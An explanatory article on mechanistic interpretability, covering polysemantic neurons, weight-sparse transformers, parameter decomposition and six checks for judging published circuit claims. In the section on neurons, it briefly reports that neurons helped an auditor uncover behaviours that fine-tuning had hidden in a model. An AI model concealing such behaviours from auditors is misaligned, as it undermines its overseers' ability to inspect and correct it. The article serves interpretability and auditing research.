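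The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. A broad enough label can cover almost any list, so the label also has to be right about what the neuron ignores. This one does fairly well, since the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and round shapes inhibit it. Still, HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Under that wording, he and Nanda could agree about everything the neuron does and still disagree about whether it has one meaning.

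The essay partly concedes the point in a footnote. Its percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the overall score is only a rough guide and that it is more important to ask why meanings share a neuron.

Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could have a different role when it is active together with some unrelated neuron. This matters more for safety than the argument over labels, because a harmful mechanism could depend on a rare combination that a short description omits.

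### The technical companion

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, give the technical evidence for the essay's position. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so their results don't directly test the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. They also trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, instead of counting its meanings. They then group its strong activations into modes, each with its own computational role.

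Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. But according to the paper, some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Weak activations mattered little on average. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers on each run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a loss of 2, that would be a rise of 0.058, which typically makes the correct token about 6% less probable. But an average can hide the rare cases that worry Nanda.

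The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

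Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom mentions Colorado or anything like it. The test also barely penalises a description that leaves out a rare mode. If half of the test passages activate the neuron and 2% of those belong to a second mode, a description that misses that mode loses only one percentage point of accuracy. The 73% is a stricter measure, but it is also an overall figure for strong activations.

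### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the model is asked about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing obvious in common, and the neuron's automated description doesn't mention John, but its output means the same thing both times.

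Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This supports Cammarata's general view, but the finding covers only neurons that mix two concepts in one sentence, not neurons that serve different purposes in different sentences. Shone and Dunlap also found that the same output vector keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Facts may therefore be readable even though they have no single location, and a complete circuit for one will be large.

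### Training a model with few connections

If a circuit has too many edges to read, one can train a model with fewer edges. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They gave the model simple Python coding tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each task with everything outside it fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss.

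One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value makes the matching closing mark more likely. A small diagram can show the whole mechanism, including how the head selects where to attend, which most attribution graphs leave unexplained.

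For a model of a given size, sparser weights give clearer circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is very small by current standards. A circuit in a sparse model also isn't evidence about any other model. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations, but those maps reintroduce the reconstruction error that using neurons avoids.

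### Taking the weights apart

SAEs and transcoders divide up activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights, which are the part of the model that does the computing. Goodfire released *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, in June 2025. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. A matrix can be split this way in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any one input.

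Suppose W has two pieces, with v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The input (3, 4) has a dot product of 5 with v₁ and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 with v₂. Deleting the second piece therefore doesn't change the output, so the first piece alone explains what the matrix does here. On other inputs, the second may be the one that matters. During training, a small network estimates how important each piece is on each input. The method then turns the unimportant pieces down by random amounts, and the model's output has to stay nearly the same. The randomness makes it harder for the method to succeed with pieces that can be turned down harmlessly only in one particular combination.

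The pieces must add up to the original weights, so the decomposition leaves no error term on the full model, though pieces that add up exactly can still be the wrong ones. The procedure works on the matrices of attention heads and on MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms better than an earlier version from the same year. These networks are much simpler than a language model.

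### Matching the unit to the purpose

MLP neurons are now the sensible place to start for a first circuit in an existing model. They need no extra training, and on subject-verb agreement they give circuits about as small as SAE features do. A researcher who publishes a circuit of learned features should also report the neuron version, as Arora and colleagues recommend, to show what the learned features added.

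Neurons are also the better choice for comparing a model before and after further training, because both versions have the same neurons and a dictionary trained on one may not fit the other. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. In the same study, steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained classifier is usually the better choice for someone who has labels and only wants a detector.

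Learned features are still needed where the model has no natural units, especially in the residual stream. Transcoders are useful for testing whether one feature affects another in the same way on every prompt, because their edge weights at a single position don't depend on the input. In both cases it is worth repeating the analysis with a second dictionary trained from a different starting point. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be useful for steering, but it is weak evidence about how the model works.

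A weight-sparse model suits someone who wants to see an entire mechanism, including the attention, and doesn't need it to come from a model in use. Parameter decomposition might eventually offer something similar for existing models. None of these units is yet good enough to show that a model has no hidden mechanism of some kind, because dictionaries have error terms, descriptions of neurons leave out rare modes, and a weight-sparse model is not the model being investigated.

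## Checking a circuit before believing it

A circuit is a claim about how a model produces a behaviour, whatever units it uses as nodes. One high faithfulness score is weak evidence for that claim. Readers can run six checks on a published circuit.

### 1. Recompute the scores

A faithfulness score should survive a reasonable change in the ablation, and often it doesn't. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such score:

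- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The indirect-object circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in its original test, which replaced nodes outside the circuit with their averages at each position. Miller and colleagues changed the test's design one choice at a time.

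| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, clearly so only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The first row is the most worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in that form, as a set of edges at particular positions. When tested this way, the circuit typically favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

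The choice in the last row can change a score greatly. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

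No single ablation is correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. In one program, an edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Swapping in the activation from another prompt changes nothing, so under that ablation the edge can be left out. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to run the search and to define the reference circuit, all three search algorithms they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

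The benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025 fixes many of these choices, which makes methods easier to compare, but a good score on it holds only for those choices. A circuit that scores 0.9 under one ablation and 0.4 under another may still support a narrower claim than the original one.

### 2. Compare it with random circuits

A faithfulness of 0.8 is weak evidence for a circuit if most circuits of the same size also reach 0.8. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compares the claimed circuit with 100 random circuits of that size and counts how many are less faithful. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the claimed circuit beats at least 90% of such circuits only if it beats at least 96 of the 100.

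The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit that size usually lacks something the task needs. If it includes each edge with a probability of 0.9, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing all of a given set of 68 edges.

Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The second removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. The third checks for unnecessary edges by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges, and recording how much the score changes. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing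 it changes the score no more than removing the random edge did.

| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing left without it | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. The induction and Python documentation circuits, which did better on the strict tests, came from toy transformers.

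Passing either of the first two tests means only that the researchers found no difference, and they can easily miss one if they use too few prompts. A circuit that scores below the full model on 7 of 10 prompts passes the first test, while one that does so on 700 of 1,000 fails. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

The damage done by removing a circuit may be an unreliable measure of its importance. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing activations with those from partner prompts did less harm when applied to the whole model than when applied only to the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

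### 3. Look for rival circuits

Even if a circuit does well on both of these checks, another may do equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

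Many of these explanations contradict each other. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same outputs, but their intermediate steps can differ. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "both" are true, whereas "A without B" and "B without A" are false. Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

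Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced this number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are not transformers, and the circuits only had to give the right output. Requiring that the model fail without the circuit would presumably eliminate some of them. But anyone who claims that a circuit is the only explanation now has to show that it is, and choosing the smallest candidate was not enough to do so in these experiments.

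Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check for alternatives by repeating the search with a different method, a different sample of prompts and a different order of testing. They can then search once more with some of the circuit's main parts excluded. If a second circuit does as well as the first, the next step is to find an intervention for which the two predict different results.

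### 4. Check that the intervention uses a normal pathway

An intervention can produce the expected output through a route that the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which lies halfway between the first two units:

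1. The hidden units are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second.
2. Along the chosen direction, the runs have components of 3.54 and 0.71. The patch adds the difference, 2.83, along that direction, which is the vector (2, 2, 0).
3. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is exactly the same as in a run with x = 5, although the third unit is still 1. The patch activated the dormant unit by using the variation in the disconnected one.

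MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each layer's output matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of neuron activations, and changes within that space don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which of the two names came first, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream just after that layer. To test each direction, they removed its component in the null space of the relevant later weights and patched along the rest. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed.

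| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the model by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction's effect hardly depends on such a part. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original, so finding such a direction isn't evidence that the layer learned anything about names.

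Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that the test would also rule out good directions. In the three-unit network, they patch along the third unit, which does carry the signal. If they keep only the part of this direction that the output weights act on, the output goes from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

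That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. Patching along a direction requires rescaling that part to length 1, which gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, so the test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the labels are artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden units makes the directions swap roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different modules.

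Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, since the model performs the task with 91.6% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several modules share the signal, so a module still matters if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference.

Both sides agree that these directions exist and change the output. The patch is good evidence that the layer could carry the signal, but not that it normally does, and a circuit is a claim about what normally happens. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which suggests the disagreement had narrowed.

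A more general warning sign is a learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole activation shifts the logit difference by 2 and patching a learned direction shifts it by 6, patching the rest must shift it by about −4. The direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the part of the activation that pushes the other way, not because it isolates the concept better.

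Training often selects such directions. Using movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz learned a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B's last state before the output. They trained it with the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows. The direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across the six small models they mapped, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the input. In earlier layers, the cross-entropy directions had effects at some places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

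A researcher should therefore always report the whole-activation patch beside the learned one. By this comparison, even the residual-stream direction in the table has an unexplained excess of 17 points. The comparison can still miss a misleading patch. In the three-unit network, the whole patch and the misleading one both give 5, so it is worth removing the ignored part as well.

Replacement models can also reach the right output by a different mechanism. Suppose the original model turns feature A into B and B into C. A cross-layer transcoder could learn one feature that reads A and writes both B and C. The outputs would match on all ordinary text, but switching off B would remove C only in the original. To detect the difference, researchers have to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this in their perturbation tests and found that the two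 models' responses diverged further with each layer.

### 5. Change the prompts, the training run and the model size

A circuit found on one set of prompts may include parts that matter only for those prompts and omit others that matter elsewhere. A circuit that doesn't generalize will be less faithful on prompts with new names, new templates or rephrased sentences. Its output should be compared with the full model's output rather than the right answer, since the full model may also get a rephrased prompt wrong.

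Small changes in wording can change a circuit's score. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary …, John") than when it came second. Their prompts all came from the same 15 templates, so freer paraphrases could produce larger differences. Learned directions can also depend too much on the prompts used to find them. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search can overfit when the training sentences contain only a few names, and they tested their directions on new names, objects, places and templates. Wu and colleagues cite a more encouraging result: interventions on the language model Alpaca matched the predicted output about 85% of the time even on prompts unlike those used for training.

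Testing a circuit on prompts that should break the behaviour is just as useful, because a circuit that explains a mistake is more convincing than one tested only on successes. For example, GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit produces a wrong answer on prompts with reversed war dates.

Circuits also differ between training runs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested sets of attention heads by swapping in their activations from another prompt and counting how often the answer changed as intended. For the indirect-object task, at a threshold below the 0.95 mentioned earlier, a search of all 144 heads found exactly one sufficient pair in each of five models trained from other starting points, but none in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

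The size of the smallest sufficient set can also change within a training run. In one of the language models, it grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. A threshold exaggerates such changes, because a set whose success rate slips from 0.951 to 0.949 no longer counts as sufficient. The number of interventions needed to confirm that a set clears the threshold grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a set that clears it by 0.01 needs about 25 times as many as one that clears it by 0.05.

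Finding the same features in models of different sizes is not enough to conclude that the models share a working circuit. Hanna and Ameisen found features for a planned word such as "accountant" even in Qwen-3 models that performed poorly at choosing between "a" and "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these features active when they failed to produce "an" than when they succeeded, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many active either way. The features can also differ between tasks. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

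### 6. Predict the result before running the intervention

The last check is to write down a prediction before the experiment, including the sign and size of the effect and a control. An explanation made up afterwards can fit almost any result, especially if the researcher also chose the layer and strength of the intervention after seeing the results. For example, a researcher might predict that removing four features of the circuit will lower the logit difference from 3 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and that removing four random features of similar strength will change it by less than 0.2. The circuit fails the check if the sign is wrong, the size is far off, or removing the random features has as large an effect.

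The best predictions are ones that would be wrong if a rival explanation were true. For example, when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, the effect of the "accountant" feature weakened. If that feature had raised the logit of "an" directly, its effect would have stayed the same. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by adding a sentence about Mary. Their circuit implied that repeating the right name would cause errors, and it did.

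Formal registration of claims is still rare. *Same behavior, different mechanism* registered 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and live interventions confirmed 220 of them. In 89% of cases, the number of interventions needed fell within the range predicted beforehand. This is a good model for how to register a claim, although the predicted ranges were for the number of interventions needed rather than the size of an effect.

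### What a report of a circuit should state

Miller and colleagues recommend describing the whole evaluation procedure precisely, because readers can't interpret a score without that description. The table shows what a summary with enough detail might look like for an invented feature circuit.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts | "Are" or "is" after a plural subject; 300 prompt pairs for the search, 200 new pairs and 100 rephrasings for testing |
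| Measure | Logit difference, averaged over prompts before dividing |
| Ablation | Nodes outside the circuit take their values from the partner prompt, at every position |
| Size | 90 nodes (78 features and 12 error terms) and 640 edges |
| Scores | Faithfulness 0.82 on new pairs, with the middle half between 0.61 and 1.04, and 0.70 on rephrasings; completeness 0.15 |
| Other ablations | Faithfulness 0.74 with averages and 0.49 with zeros |
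| Comparisons | More faithful than all 100 random circuits of the same size; a second search shared 60 of the 90 nodes |
| Error terms | Faithfulness falls to 0.55 without them |
| Predictions | 9 of 12 interventions came out as predicted; all three failures described |

The error terms need their own score because a node count such as "12 of 90" can understate how much they contribute. Failed predictions should be reported with their prompts and measured effects, which another researcher can use to find the part of the model that the circuit left out.
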